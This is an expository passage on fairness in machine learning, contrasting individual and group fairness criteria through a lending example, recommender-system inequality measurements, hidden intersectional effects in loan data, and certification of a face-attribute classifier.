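A similarity measure can introduce the bias that the test is supposed to detect. If a college measures applicants by exam marks, and one group went to worse schools, two equally able students can have very different marks. The college can then treat them very differently and still pass the test. Dwork and colleagues note that one argument for affirmative action is that the strongest members of a disadvantaged group resemble the strongest members of the other group, whatever their marks. They allow for adjusting the measure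 accordingly, but choosing the adjustment raises much the same dispute as choosing a group metric.

Individual and group criteria can also contradict each other. Dwork and colleagues describe a lender with a better and a worse loan offer, and a measure that counts people as alike if they are in the same credit band. In a population of 1,000, their proportions give these numbers:

| | Minority | Majority |
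|---|---|---|
| Low credit score | 90 | 90 |
| High credit score | 10 | 810 |

A lender that shows the better offer to everyone with a high credit score treats similar people alike, but the offer reaches 10% of the minority and 90% of the majority. If the lender also wants statistical parity, it has to ignore credit scores. Similarly, a classifier with equalised odds can reach parity between groups with different base rates only if it works like a lottery.

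Dwork and colleagues' solution keeps parity and similar treatment within each group, but relaxes similar treatment between groups. In this example, minority members with low scores would have an 89% chance of getting the better offer, while majority members with the same scores would have no chance of it. Whether that is a fair remedy for past injustice or unfair to the 90 people in the majority is a moral question that can't be settled with either metric, or with subgroup fairness, a middle position between group and individual criteria.

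The conflict disappears when the groups are alike. Dwork and colleagues proved that the largest parity difference an individually fair classifier can have equals the average distance, on the similarity measure, that members of one group would have to move to match the other group. For the lender, this average is 0.8 if the two credit bands are 1 apart. If it were 0.02, any individually fair classifier would come within two percentage points of parity.

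Fairness between groups does not guarantee fairness between individuals. In *Stairway to Fairness*, Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025) measured how unequal the quality of suggestions was in recommender systems, which suggest films, jobs or music. On their scale, zero is perfect equality. For one system that recommends films, inequality was 0.13 between groups defined by gender, age and occupation, and 0.71 between individual users. Some of that gap is expected, because group averages vary less than individual scores. The individual measure also treats equal quality for every user as the standard, which is stricter than similar treatment for similar people.

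Testing one attribute at a time has a weakness of its own. Ceragioli and Primiero (2025), in *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part I)*, give a small set of training data in which two protected attributes hide each other's effect, as in fairness gerrymandering. With sex and marital status as the attributes and a loan as the outcome, their figures would be:

| | Unmarried | Married | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
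| Women | 90 of 100 (90%) | 180 of 240 (75%) | 79% |
| Men | 180 of 240 (75%) | 90 of 100 (90%) | 79% |

A system given only an applicant's sex, or only their marital status, predicts a 79% chance for everyone, so it looks fair on each attribute. Given both, it predicts 90% for some applicants and 75% for others who are otherwise the same. Ceragioli and Primiero propose a logical proof system that uses a diagram of causes to determine when adding an attribute can't change the prediction. This kind of diagram is easier to draw for a loan form, where every feature has a name, than for the pixels of a photograph.

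Editing a photograph avoids part of this problem, because the person's other attributes stay in the picture. But an auditor who makes only one edit at a time can miss a combined effect. Suppose a smile detector with a threshold of 0.5 gives a face a score of 0.56, and darkening the skin and ageing the face each lower the score by 0.04. Either edit alone gives a score of 0.52, so the detector still labels the face as smiling, but both together give 0.48, and the label changes. Using LASSI, Peychev and colleagues could prove that the label stayed the same for 95% to 99% of faces when they varied skin tone, age or hair colour alone, and for 86.5% when they trained and tested LASSI on all three at once.
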